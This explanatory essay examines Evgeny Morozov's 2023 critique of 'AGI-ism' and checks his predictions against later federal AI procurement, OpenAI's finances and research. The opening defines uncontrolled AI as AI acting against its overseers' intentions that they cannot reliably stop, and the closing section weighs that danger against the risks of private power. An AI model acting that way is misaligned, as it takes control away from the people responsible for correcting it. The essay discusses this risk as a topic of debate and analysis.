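# Evgeny Morozov's "The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence" and his critique of AGI-ism

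## What is AGI-ism, and why did Morozov call it the true threat?

"The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence" is an opinion essay by the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, published in the *New York Times* on 30 June 2023. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, or, in the phrase Morozov takes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "systems that are generally smarter than humans". Much of the public worry about AGI in 2023 was about uncontrolled AI, meaning AI that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and that they cannot reliably stop. Morozov calls this the "robot rebellion" and considers it a distraction. He argues that the real dangers of AGI are political, that they come from an ideology common among the people trying to build it, which he calls AGI-ism, and that they would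 remain even if every machine did exactly what its makers wanted.

Morozov was born in Belarus in 1984 and holds a doctorate in the history of science from Harvard. He became known for two books on the politics of the internet, *The Net Delusion* (2011) and *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013).

Morozov's 2013 book attacked what he called solutionism, the habit of recasting social problems as problems that for-profit technology can solve. For example, a person who cannot afford health insurance gets an app with reminders to exercise. In 2013 he mostly objected to the search for neat, computable answers to messy questions. By 2023 he had shifted his emphasis to profit, arguing that solutionism turns matters that "belong in the public domain" into opportunities for entrepreneurs. He presents AGI-ism as the same habit with a much larger promise.

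### The spring of 2023

In February 2023, a few months before the essay appeared, Altman set out OpenAI's position in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that AGI could increase abundance, turbocharge the economy and speed up scientific discovery, but would also bring serious risks of misuse, accidents and social disruption. Because the upside was so great, he thought it neither possible nor desirable for society to stop AGI's development forever.

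Others wanted at least a delay. In March an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This is existential risk in the usual sense, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The signatories included the heads of three leading AI companies: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

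Altman was also touring the world to meet lawmakers, a campaign that Morozov describes as a charm offensive. In June, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World" on the site of his firm, a16z. He meant it as an answer to what he saw as hysteria among politicians in Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023). Andreessen called the idea that AI might decide to kill people "a profound category error" and described developing the technology as a moral obligation.

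Andreessen and the signatories of the pause letter disagreed sharply about extinction but agreed about much else. In the letter, the signatories too look forward to "a flourishing future with AI" once the systems are safe. Morozov is interested in this common ground, although the letter also contains a line he might have written, that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

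### What AGI-ists believe

Morozov defines AGI-ism as the belief that AGI is inevitable, that a safe version of it would benefit everyone, and that there is no better way to improve human life or intelligence.

Each claim has some basis in what the companies wrote, though they seldom put it so bluntly. Altman's February post concedes that progress "could hit a wall", so the claim of inevitability is less a forecast about engineering than a judgement that nobody can or should call the project off. The claim of universal benefit reflects OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity, which the company repeated in June 2026 in *Built for broad benefit*. That is an aim, and Altman's post treats the fair sharing of benefits as an unsettled question. Morozov objects to putting AGI's safety first while treating its benefits as more or less given. For the claim that there is no better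 way, he points to Altman's remark that humanity probably needs AGI to survive because its problems are too big to solve without better tools.

The rest of the essay depends on Morozov's next claim, that AGI-ism is, "unbeknown to its proponents", an offshoot of neoliberalism, the political programme of privatisation, competition, free trade and deregulation. Borrowing the words of Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister of the 1980s, he says neoliberals believe there is no alternative to the market. Morozov thinks AGI, or at least the rush to build it, is more likely to give capitalism's "most destructive creed" a powerful new ally than to end capitalism. Altman had suggested that the technology might end capitalism in an interview covered by *OpenAI founder Sam Altman says he can imagine ways that ChatGPT ‘breaks capitalism’* (Bove, 2023).

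The word "unbeknown" matters because Morozov is describing what AI developers' project does, not what they believe. Walter Donway, a defender of free markets who answered the essay for Econlib, objected that he had seen no evidence that AI developers were more neoliberal than other businesspeople. That would be a strong reply to a claim about their opinions. But an engineer may vote for higher taxes, distrust big companies and sincerely hope that AGI will end poverty, and still spend the working day helping a private firm take over something a city used to run. A survey of engineers' politics could therefore neither confirm nor refute Morozov's claim. Testing it would require looking at what happens to public institutions when AGI companies try to sell to them.

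Morozov argues that AGI-ism and neoliberalism share three assumptions, which he calls biases. The market bias is the assumption that private actors outperform public ones, the adaptation bias that adjusting to conditions is better than changing them, and the efficiency bias that efficiency matters more than social concerns. He makes quite a different kind of argument about each.

### The market bias

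Morozov's main example is Uber, the ride-hailing company, which once courted cities as a substitute for public transport. Its fares were very low because investors covered its enormous losses, expecting self-driving cars to soon eliminate the cost of drivers. The cars did not arrive in time, the investors wanted their money back, and Uber raised its prices. Passengers who had come to rely on it instead of buses and trains were, as he puts it, left on the sidewalk.

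He expects AGI companies to repeat the pattern, with public bodies in the position of the passengers. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. AGI companies sell their services below cost at first, with investors making up the difference.
2. Public bodies that believe private firms do things better take up these services and come to depend on them.
3. The investors eventually require a return.
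4. The companies therefore raise prices, and the bodies that now depend on them have to pay.

The argument rests mainly on dependence. A price rise would only be an annoyance if a hospital or welfare office could drop the service and go back to doing the work itself, but it becomes a transfer of power once the staff have gone and the old system no longer exists. Morozov also thinks AGI is a worse case than Uber because of its scope. A taxi app can displace a bus route, while a system that can do most intellectual work might be considered for almost any public service. He asks whether a town that regrets handing its transport to a fragile start-up would want to do the same with welfare, waste collection and public safety.

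None of this requires AGI to exist. Morozov's example is Theranos, the start-up that promised to transform health care with a new kind of blood test. The technology never worked, yet the company won over much of the American elite and harmed patients. An exciting enough promise can draw institutions in by itself. Morozov's argument therefore depends unusually little on technical forecasts, since it holds whether AGI is two years away or impossible.

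In his February post, Altman points out that OpenAI capped the returns its shareholders could earn, and that the nonprofit governing it could override commercial interests. Fortune (2023) reported that he said at an event in Abu Dhabi that he would not take OpenAI public soon, because a company with superintelligence might make decisions that stock-market investors "would view very strangely". Morozov gives such assurances little credit, because OpenAI had accepted billions from Microsoft, was thinking of raising far more, and would have to earn that money back from somebody. He is harsher about Andreessen's statement that AI is "owned by people and controlled by people". He replies that corporations own most modern technology and will collect the fees for saving the world.

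Morozov adds that people similarly welcomed Airbnb as a rescue for the middle class, Tesla as a remedy for global warming, and Facebook as the way to connect poorer countries. None of these companies, he says, did what their admirers hoped. The examples support an inductive argument that AGI companies will disappoint too, because they have the same combination of a social mission and impatient investors. Later evidence can show whether the price rises he predicted have happened.

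### The adaptation bias

This is the hardest of the three to understand from its name. In his reply, *New York Times Demands Caricatures in Talking About AI*, the economist Dean Baker disputes the other two at length but skips this one, saying he does not know what it means.

Morozov explains it with a scheme from Chicago. In 2017 a technology venture tried to relieve crowding on a subway line by offering passengers rewards for travelling outside peak hours. The city could also relieve crowding by running more trains and repairing the track, but that costs a great deal and needs political agreement. The venture's scheme was cheaper, requiring an app and some prizes, and it helped Chicagoans adapt to a deteriorating service.

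If the technology worked perfectly, the trains at eight in the morning would be less packed, passengers would complain less, and the city would have less reason to find the money for repairs, though the track would be as bad as before. The premises of this argument are that technology makes a bad condition easier to bear, that public discontent is a large part of what forces governments to change such conditions, and that relief reduces the discontent. The conclusion is that a fix can do harm by succeeding. Morozov grants that apps for tracking spending, calories and exercise are "occasionally helpful", but argues that they leave the causes of poverty and obesity unchanged. For example, an app can remind someone to take a walk, but it takes politics to explain and fix a town's lack of places to walk.

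AGI would be the most versatile device of this sort yet, offering some relief for nearly every complaint. Morozov also finds the bias in what AGI's builders expect of public institutions. He quotes Altman as saying that he is nervous about how quickly institutions can adapt, and that this is a reason to release AI systems early, while they are still weak. Altman argued similarly in other statements of the period. In the February post, he wrote that gradual release gives institutions "time to understand what's happening", adapt the economy and put regulation in place. In tweets that Fortune (2023) reported the same month, he wrote that institutions needed enough time "to figure out what to do". The pause letter likewise proposed to "give society a chance to adapt".

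This is sensible enough as safety advice, and anyone who expects AGI soon would probably want institutions to have more time. Morozov asks why institutions should only adapt, with companies deciding what to build while schools, courts and parliaments get ready for it. Altman's post does say that the world's institutions will need strengthening, but his stated purpose is to prepare them for complex decisions about AGI. He doesn't consider that a public institution might have its own plan for making people more intelligent, and that the technology might have to fit that plan.

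### The efficiency bias

Morozov traces the preference for efficiency to "The Problem of Social Cost", a 1960 article by the economist Ronald Coase. To illustrate its central idea, suppose a factory's smoke does $100 of damage to a laundry next door, and a filter would cost $60. If the law gives the laundry a right to clean air, the factory will buy the filter, since that is cheaper than paying for the damage. If the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry will do better to offer the factory, say, $70 to install one. Provided that bargaining costs nothing, the factory installs the filter either way, and the law affects only who pays.

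Morozov reads this as advice that the factory and its victims should stay out of court, because private bargaining reaches the efficient result with less trouble. This ignores the question of who was in the wrong. He sees the same tradeoff in climate policy, where heavy polluters can pay to carry on much as before. He argues that civic virtues erode when prices replace judgements about justice.

He then turns to universities, hospitals and newspapers, which all do things that make no commercial sense. A university keeps a history class with a handful of students, and a newspaper prints an investigation into corruption abroad that few people will read. The rest of the institution quietly subsidises this work because somebody there believes it is part of what the place is for. Hardly anyone writes this down, and Morozov says AI is trained on documents such as annual reports, which leave it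 out.

An AGI told to make the university run better would work from records of enrolments, costs and revenue, and by those measures the history class is waste. Morozov compares the result to hiring ruthless consultants. They also bring data, and their remedies tend to miss the "messy interplay of values, missions and traditions" that holds an institution together.

Morozov argues that a cleverer system would repeat the consultants' mistake because of how current AI learns. Older AI systems worked from explicit rules, so somebody had to understand the subject first. To predict falling apples, such a system needed a Newton to supply a theory of gravity. Newer systems learn from examples, and one that is shown millions of falling apples will predict the next fall very well with no theory at all. That may be good enough for apples. But a hospital under severe financial pressure behaves like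 a business, and a system that learned about medicine by observing such hospitals would conclude, accurately, that hospitals favour profitable treatments. It could not learn the Hippocratic oath from that behaviour. More data of the same kind would not help, because the fault lies in the institutions it learned from, which, on Morozov's account, neoliberal policy had already distorted.

The argument depends on three premises: the civic purposes of institutions leave few traces in data, AI learns only from those traces, and whoever uses AI to "fix" an institution will act on what the AI has learned. If all three hold, the fix removes whatever was not already covering its costs. How well the contrast with Newton describes the AI systems of 2026 is a separate question, and technical change is more likely to date this part of the essay than any other.

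### Intelligence outside the head

Thatcher also said that there is no such thing as society. Morozov thinks AGI's supporters share this view without meaning to, because the intelligence they hope to reproduce exists inside individual heads. Andreessen's essay is typical. It begins from the finding that smarter people do better at almost everything, from school and work to health and parenting, then argues that intelligence drives all human progress and that AI can give everyone more of it.

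Morozov answers that intelligence is a product of institutions as well as of individual minds. It is easier to be clever on a fellowship at a great library than while working several jobs in a town without a bookshop. If so, scholarships, schools and public libraries also increase human intelligence, and they are fairly well tried. The belief that nothing better than AGI is available seems to overlook them. This is why he suggests that the government fund a "Manhattan Project" for culture and education. His argument also implies that if the three biases deprive such institutions of money and purpose, a project meant to amplify people's intelligence could reduce it.

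Morozov does not dismiss fears of uncontrolled AI. He writes at the end of the essay that AGI "may or may not prove an existential threat", depending on whether a robot rebellion happens and how it goes, but that AGI-ism already is one. He is using "existential" in two senses. Nothing in the essay suggests that market-minded policy will cause human extinction. He argues instead that AGI-ism threatens the survival of public institutions and of the habit of solving problems through them. His argument requires only that companies keep promising AGI and public bodies keep believing them, regardless of when AGI will arrive or whether anyone can control it.

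## Do the steps of the argument hold, and have its predictions come true?

Walter Donway's reply for Econlib makes the free-market case against the essay, complaining that Morozov's real target is capitalism and that AI is only the occasion for attacking it. The essay's evidence largely supports this complaint. Uber, Theranos and the Chicago subway scheme are not AI cases, and Morozov's conclusions from them would apply to almost any for-profit service a city might buy. Morozov says openly that he is attacking an economic creed, so the complaint is not much of an objection, but with these examples readers in 2023 had to take the application to AI on trust.

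Donway is more persuasive when he objects to Morozov's choice of examples. He argues that a few disappointments from the past decade are not enough to condemn markets, which have also supplied plentiful food, new medicines and worldwide transport. Morozov lists companies that disappointed their admirers but never says how many did not, so readers can't tell how often this happens. Donway's own list is also selective because it includes only successes, and governments paid for the roads and much of the basic research behind the medicines. Neither list helps much with the narrower question of what happens when an unprofitable company sells to a public body below cost.

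Donway also writes that no company has the power to force a technology on a public institution. This is true of the first contract, but Morozov worries about the next one, which the institution signs after its staff have reorganised their work around the product. The people who depend on a public service also rarely choose its suppliers. Donway's remaining point, that AI developers are no more neoliberal than other businesspeople, does not answer Morozov's claim about effects. A better test of that claim is what public bodies have bought since 2023 and what they now pay.

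### Subsidised services, then retrenchment

Morozov predicted that AGI companies would begin with "the charm offensive of heavily subsidized services" and then make dependent users and agencies bear the cost of making the companies profitable. American federal contracts are a fairly close test of this prediction.

The General Services Administration (GSA) is the US government's central purchasing agency. In August, GSA (2025) announced that federal agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, for $1 per agency for a year. The government had previously paid $191 per user a year, according to a spokesperson quoted in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. Six days later, GSA (2025) announced a $1 deal with Anthropic for all three branches of government, and Google charged 47 cents per agency for its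 Gemini models. By May 2026 the deals had made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people across government, a GSA official said in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*.

So the charm offensive happened, almost exactly as Morozov described it. The retrenchment is harder to judge.

OpenAI's $1 deal ended on 30 September 2026. Under the new 27-month deal, agencies pay by the token, a fragment of text that AI companies use to measure usage. They get half off the usual rate and have no minimum order, according to GSA. OpenAI also waived a monthly licence fee of $15 per user (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). In October Anthropic moved to the same kind of pricing, with a 40 percent discount (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google kept its price at 47 cents and extended the offer until 28 February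 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

Metered pricing is a steep rise from the $1 contracts, but it may be a cut from the price before the promotion. At a 50 percent discount, an agency spends the old $191 per user only if each user consumes $382 worth of tokens a year at list price, or about $32 a month. An office where people occasionally ask ChatGPT to edit a letter would pay less than it did before August 2025, while one that runs AI agents on long tasks all day could pay many times more. GSA's announcement gives no total cost, so it is hard to tell which kind of office is typical.

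Metering also moves the risk of heavy use from the company to the agency. Wilkinson cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that customers find such costs hard to predict, partly because vendors do not make clear how they count tokens. Innisfil, a town in Ontario, faced a similar problem when it subsidised Uber rides instead of starting a bus service. Morozov links to a 2019 Bloomberg article about the town as evidence of Uber's price rises, but the town itself raised the fares and capped subsidised trips at thirty a month, because residents used the service so much that the bill exceeded its budget.

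Whether agencies are trapped matters more, since a buyer who can leave has little to fear from a price rise. Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement law specialist at George Washington University, argues that the deals may not tie agencies to a product technically, but that people get attached to a tool and hate moving their work out of it, FedScoop reported. She had predicted in March that agencies' bargaining power "will not survive renewal". ProPublica found that Microsoft had deliberately offered the government free cybersecurity products for a limited period to win billions in later revenue and shut out competitors. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) describes how the free upgrades locked agencies in and compares them to the AI deals. Microsoft's offer is a better analogy than Uber because the customer is the same and the sales technique is almost the same.

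However, the renewals do not look like terms that companies dictated to captive customers. Three suppliers are competing for the work, two gave large discounts without a minimum purchase, and the third is still nearly free. Federal officials also knew the promotion would end. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he did not think the renewal price was "going to be $1". Private firms are also not alone in charging for a service that was once free. *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reported that the government's own AI platform stopped being free to agencies around the start of September.

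On this evidence, Morozov was right about the subsidy and about who would bear the costs when it ended. His prediction of "aggressive price hikes" has not yet come true. A harder test comes at the end of 2028, when OpenAI's discount expires and agencies will have had more than three years to forget how to work without OpenAI's products.

### How strong is the pressure to raise prices?

Morozov supported his forecast with an estimate that running ChatGPT cost $700,000 a day, or about $256 million a year. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Its costs were therefore about $20.9 billion over 92 days, or $227 million a day. OpenAI now spends in about 27 hours what the 2023 estimate implied for a year, though the newer figure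 covers the whole company, including research and training, while the estimate covered only running ChatGPT. Even so, OpenAI spent $2.09 for each dollar of revenue, so it has to change something.

The wider industry is under similar pressure. The Next Web reported in October 2026 (*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*) that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had promised more than $3 trillion in future spending, including leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The companies need to earn that money back, but their commitments are not evidence that prices have risen or will rise. If they build more data centres than customers want, prices could fall, much as the price of carrying data fell after telephone companies laid too much fibre in the 1990s.

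The price of a given level of ability has dropped a long way since the essay. OpenAI charged $30 for each million tokens fed into GPT-4 in March 2023 and $1.25 for the far more capable GPT-5 in August 2025. ChatGPT's standard subscription stayed at $20 a month over the same period, although OpenAI added a $200 tier above it. Dina names "aggressive price cuts" among the reasons for OpenAI's growth in the third quarter of 2026. (A lower price per token can still mean a bigger bill, since an agent working for hours uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question.)

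Morozov's reasoning skips a step here, because a company can give investors a return without raising prices for existing users. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and expected them to bring in about $1 billion a year, which is small beside its losses. A company may also find richer customers or cheaper ways to run its models. Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 15 percent on revenue of $16.96 billion in the same quarter, compared with OpenAI's minus 109 percent, though Dina notes that the two companies count revenue differently. An AI company can apparently get close to profit while giving public bodies a discount.

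Self-driving cars have also advanced since 2023, when Morozov wrote that they "were still a pipe dream" at the time Uber's investors lost patience. In February 2026 Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, said it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. That is a small share of urban travel, but it is an ordinary commercial service. The self-driving cars that were meant to justify Uber's low fares did arrive, but later than promised and from another company, as Uber had sold its self-driving division in 2020. An agency that signs up with an AI company because of what it expects the technology to do in ten years could likewise find that the technology arrives but a different company supplies it.

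### Does AI put off reform?

The adaptation bias is difficult to test because researchers can't count reforms that never happened, but a comparison of cities could provide evidence. Suppose a hundred cities have long waiting lists for repairs to public housing, and fifty of them buy an AI system that answers tenants promptly and keeps them informed. If Morozov is right, complaints in those fifty should fall first, and spending on repairs should then fall behind that of similar cities. If the system aids reform, for example by showing officials which buildings are worst, spending should keep pace or fix more homes. Nobody seems to have done such a study.

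There is some evidence for the psychology behind Morozov's argument. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein, reports six experiments on whether people would back such a tax. Support was lower when participants could also choose a cheap alternative, enrolling households in a green-energy plan by default. Telling participants how little the alternative would achieve, and playing down the cost of the tax, removed the effect. So a cheap fix can reduce support for an expensive one, at least while people overestimate the fix. That condition is worrying in the case of AGI because people expect a great deal from it. But people's answers in an experiment are weak evidence of how a city would set its budget.

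Chicago is a poor example. In January 2017 the city's transit authority secured about $1 billion in federal money towards a $2.1 billion reconstruction that included part of the Red Line, where the rewards scheme ran. Major construction began in 2019. Such a small scheme was always unlikely to determine whether the railway was rebuilt. But the city did not have to choose between helping riders adapt and repairing the railway, and Morozov gives no reason to think that cities usually have to.

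### Coase and the price of carbon

Morozov writes that Coase's article "preaches" that a factory and its victims should stay out of court and bargain. This fits the popular summary of Coase better than it fits the article. Coase began by assuming that bargaining costs nothing, but he called the assumption very unrealistic and spent much of the article on what happens without it.

In the example of the factory and the laundry, with $100 of damage and a $60 filter, a deal can save the two sides at most $40 between them, so they won't make one if the lawyers would cost $50. If the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry suffers $100 of damage that a $60 filter would have prevented, but if the laundry has a right to clean air, the factory fits the filter without any negotiation. When bargaining is this expensive, the law determines whether the air is clean as well as who pays. Coase even thought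 government regulation might work better than bargaining for smoke, which affects so many people that they could hardly all negotiate. He ended by agreeing with the economist Frank Knight that such questions finally "dissolve into a study of aesthetics and morals".

Part of Morozov's complaint holds. Coase treated harm as reciprocal: the laundry's demand for clean air harms the factory, just as the smoke harms the laundry. His economic analysis leaves out the view that the factory is simply in the wrong. But it is a mistake to present Coase's article as advice to avoid the courts.

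Morozov also conflates two climate policies when he describes "taxing carbon" as a scheme that lets polluters buy credits. Under a carbon tax, the government sets a price per tonne and companies decide how much to emit, while under tradable permits, the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell the right to emit within that limit. The article he links to is about the windfall that Europe's big polluters made from carbon credits, which are part of a permit system. Free permits did enrich some of them, but it does not follow that polluters as a group could "continue as before", because the limit falls over time. By 2023, emissions under the European system were about 47 percent below their 2005 level, according to the European Commission, though cheap renewable power and other policies also contributed. A person may still object on moral grounds that a right to pollute should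 not be for sale, and the essay would have been stronger if Morozov had made that objection without claiming that the policy changes nothing.

### Prediction without theory

The essay's technical claim is that systems such as ChatGPT have no theory of gravity even when they predict that an apple will fall. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested a very similar claim in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They simulated planets orbiting under Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on the sequences of positions. It learned to predict a planet's next position very accurately.

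The researchers then tested whether the model had found the law that produced the orbits. They trained it further on a few examples of the force acting on planets, and checked its predictions of the force elsewhere. Under Newton's law, the force grows with the product of the two masses and shrinks with the square of the distance. A model that based its predictions on this law should have needed only a few examples, but this one did badly. The formula that best described its predictions looked nothing like Newton's law, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Several large language models, whose training text surely included Newton's law, also failed to recover it when the researchers gave them force measurements in a prompt.

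This supports Morozov quite well. A system can predict very accurately without having a usable theory, and the failure may show only when somebody asks a slightly different question. However, the model in the main experiment was trained only on orbits, and the language models date from 2025.

The mathematics of 2026 is hard to reconcile with Morozov's general claim. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. That month OpenAI's AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a basic problem in logic grows exponentially with the problem's size. Both results came with proofs that a computer could check line by line. Observing millions of examples doesn't help finish such a proof, because a pattern may hold in every case anyone has checked and fail in the next. The refutation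 is especially hard to reconcile with Morozov's claim because many researchers had built their work on the hypothesis, and a system that merely continued the patterns in their papers would have gone on assuming it.

A mathematical proof starts from stated axioms, though, and hospitals have none. Morozov says that AGI could not infer the Hippocratic oath from the behaviour of profit-driven hospitals. But language models also learn from the oath itself, from textbooks of medical ethics, and from newspaper essays criticising profit-driven hospitals, and they can describe a hospital's civic purpose. The danger is that a manager under financial pressure will ask a model to cut costs without asking about that purpose. Morozov's argument then becomes one about managers, and would apply equally to the ruthless consultants. It no longer depends on any limit to what AI can understand, so progress in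 AI does not weaken it.

### AGI or the rush to build it

Morozov writes early on that "A.G.I. — or at least the rush to build it" will strengthen neoliberalism, and afterwards he switches between the technology and the rush without saying which he means. Federal contracts and OpenAI's losses are evidence about the rush. His claim that AGI would never grasp an institution's ethos is about the finished technology, and it is hard to reconcile with the definition of AGI. A system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people could presumably read a university's archives and interview its staff as well as a good historian does.

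Real AGI might also weaken the argument from dependence. Agencies stay with a supplier largely because moving years of documents and habits to another is tedious intellectual work, which AGI could do. But an agency that had let its experts go would have nobody to check the result. Morozov's case is strongest when he keeps to the companies and their promises, which is also where he has evidence.

### A strong state

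The word "neoliberal" suggests a government that leaves things to the market, and the US government of 2026 often does not. Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) recounts that on 27 February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* described the Pentagon as "turning procurement into policy", because the terms set by the government's largest technology buyer can spread through the industry. In this case a public body overrode a private supplier's conditions, which is nearly the reverse of what Morozov warned about.

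The White House accord of September 2026 is more ambiguous. President Trump and the AI companies signed it, and in December six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. The state is involved, but the commitments are voluntary and the companies choose and pay their own auditors, so a neoliberal might welcome the arrangement.

Morozov could reply that neoliberals never wanted a weak state. The historian Quinn Slobodian argued in *Globalists* (2018) that they wanted institutions strong enough to protect markets from democratic pressure. This answers the objection that state involvement alone refutes Morozov, but it doesn't explain the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, where the government was pursuing military power and was willing to damage a successful company to get it. "Neoliberal" is too narrow a term for that, and Morozov later gave the state a larger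 role in his account.

The companies also retain some power over the state. Tillipman (2026) argues in a separate paper that the wording of OpenAI's contract allows the Pentagon any lawful use, but that OpenAI runs the models in its own cloud and controls the safety systems around them. This may constrain the military more in practice than the written restrictions Anthropic had asked for. A town or hospital that bought AI on similar terms would face the same technical control with far less bargaining power than the Pentagon.

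## Is private power a rival to the danger of uncontrolled AI, and what do other sceptics say?

A reader could take three claims from Morozov's essay: that AGI would do political harm even if it were perfectly safe, that pursuing it draws attention away from better aims, and that uncontrolled AI is not a serious danger. Morozov argues for the first two at length. He mostly jokes about the third, as with the robot vacuum cleaners whose "spotless utopia" has little room for the humans who make the dust.

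Neither the jokes nor the political argument gives any reason to think the danger is small. Suppose a town's residents fear that their water is poisoned, and somebody proves that the water company would overcharge them even for clean water. Overcharging is a real grievance, but the proof doesn't help them decide whether to drink the water. Likewise, Morozov could be right about everything companies would do with a safe AGI, and engineers could still fail to make it safe.

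Morozov's argument does have the advantage that less has to go wrong. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI working as intended would gradually corrode liberal democracy, mainly by concentrating capital. He thinks this risk deserves more attention because it requires neither malicious people nor a malfunction. Other things being equal, that makes it more likely than a loss of control, but it also matters how bad each outcome would be. In Garrison Lovely's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), an essay for the socialist magazine Jacobin, the philosopher David Chalmers says that even a 5 percent chance of human-level AI would be worth worrying about. Morozov gives no estimate for either danger, so he can't establish which deserves more effort.

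### Does fear of extinction distract people?

Morozov writes that AGI-ism "distracts from finding better ways to augment intelligence". Many critics of AI companies make the related but more testable complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, that tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less worried about AI's present harms. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a cause of present problems such as bias, or as a source of benefits, then answered questions about their concerns. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which had concerned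 them much more to begin with.

Hoes was hardly trying to help the people who fear extinction, since she announced the result by saying that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom", according to the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. A later study points the same way. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. If such warnings don't hold people's attention, they are unlikely to draw much of it away from other causes.

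These experiments measure public concern, but people can be very worried about both extinction and biased hiring software at once. Legislators have limited time and money, and may have to choose which to address. Lovely describes a possible example of future risks taking priority in law. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to share safety tests only for models that were probably larger than any they had trained by then. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called such thresholds a "massive carveout". Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a think tank concerned with AI safety, told Lovely he would like some regulation of current models too, but thought it much easier politically to regulate systems that did not yet exist. Concern about future AI may therefore have helped keep current AI unregulated, even if the public never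 stopped worrying about current AI.

Spending on AI safety is too small to have displaced much else. Lovely cites an estimate that AI safety start-ups and nonprofits received $144 million in 2022. Corporate investment in AI totalled more than $600 billion between 2020 and 2022, or about $200 billion a year, nearly 1,400 times as much. That investment is more likely than safety spending to be competing with libraries and scholarships for money.

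This fits Morozov's version of the claim fairly well, since he blames the promise of AGI more than the fear of it. Hoes and Gilardi did not test that version. Researchers could test it by asking people to divide a city's budget after reading either Altman's forecasts or an ordinary news story, then checking whether those who read the forecasts gave less to schools. Without such evidence, Morozov's claim about distraction is plausible but unproven.

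### One race, two dangers

Lovely, who describes the conflict over AI as "capitalism versus humanity", argues that critics of corporate power and people who fear extinction should be allies. He says companies cut corners on safety to release products before their rivals, which gives the public unreliable products now and makes a loss of control more likely later. Google rushed out its chatbot Bard in 2023 after the success of ChatGPT, although employees had called it "a pathological liar" in internal discussions.

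His best evidence, which also bears on Altman's assurance that OpenAI's nonprofit could override commercial interests, is what happened after the nonprofit's board fired Altman in November 2023. Within a week he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, had offered jobs to the whole staff, and nearly all of them threatened to accept. Later reporting suggested that the board acted because it distrusted Altman rather than because of an immediate safety concern, so this was not a clear test of whether safety could override profit. But it does show that the board could not remove a chief executive whom investors and staff wanted to keep.

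Some critics suspect that the industry promotes the fear of extinction to make its products seem powerful. Lovely replies that most of the nearly seven hundred signatories of the 2023 extinction statement were academics. No one from Amazon, Apple or IBM signed, nor did any Meta executive. Sincere warnings can still speed up the race to build AGI. Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher best known for arguing that AGI could kill everyone, with doing more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, partly by helping DeepMind find early funding.

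Lovely developed the argument in his book *Obsolete* (2026), which he describes in *My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*. The "alignment problem" usually means how to make AI do what people want, and sometimes also how to want the right things. Lovely adds an economic problem and a geopolitical one. Unregulated companies will do only as much alignment as helps them compete, and fear of foreign rivals drives a race to the bottom. He concludes that solving the alignment problem is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the only adequate answer is to stop trying to build machines that can replace all human labour. Morozov also thinks a safe AGI would leave the main problem unsolved, but Lovely takes the loss of control seriously as well.

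Jacobin's September 2026 response, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?*, also argues that managing AI's risks means taking on the industry's concentrated power. The reviewer notes that Lovely's book treats obsolescence as a problem of political economy, while other recent books follow workers. The review opens with a software engineer whose colleagues now answer every hard problem with "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" Claude usually solves it within minutes, and the engineer minds that nobody treats him as an authority any more. Morozov's argument needs cases like this, where the harm happens because the AI works, and his 2023 examples included none.

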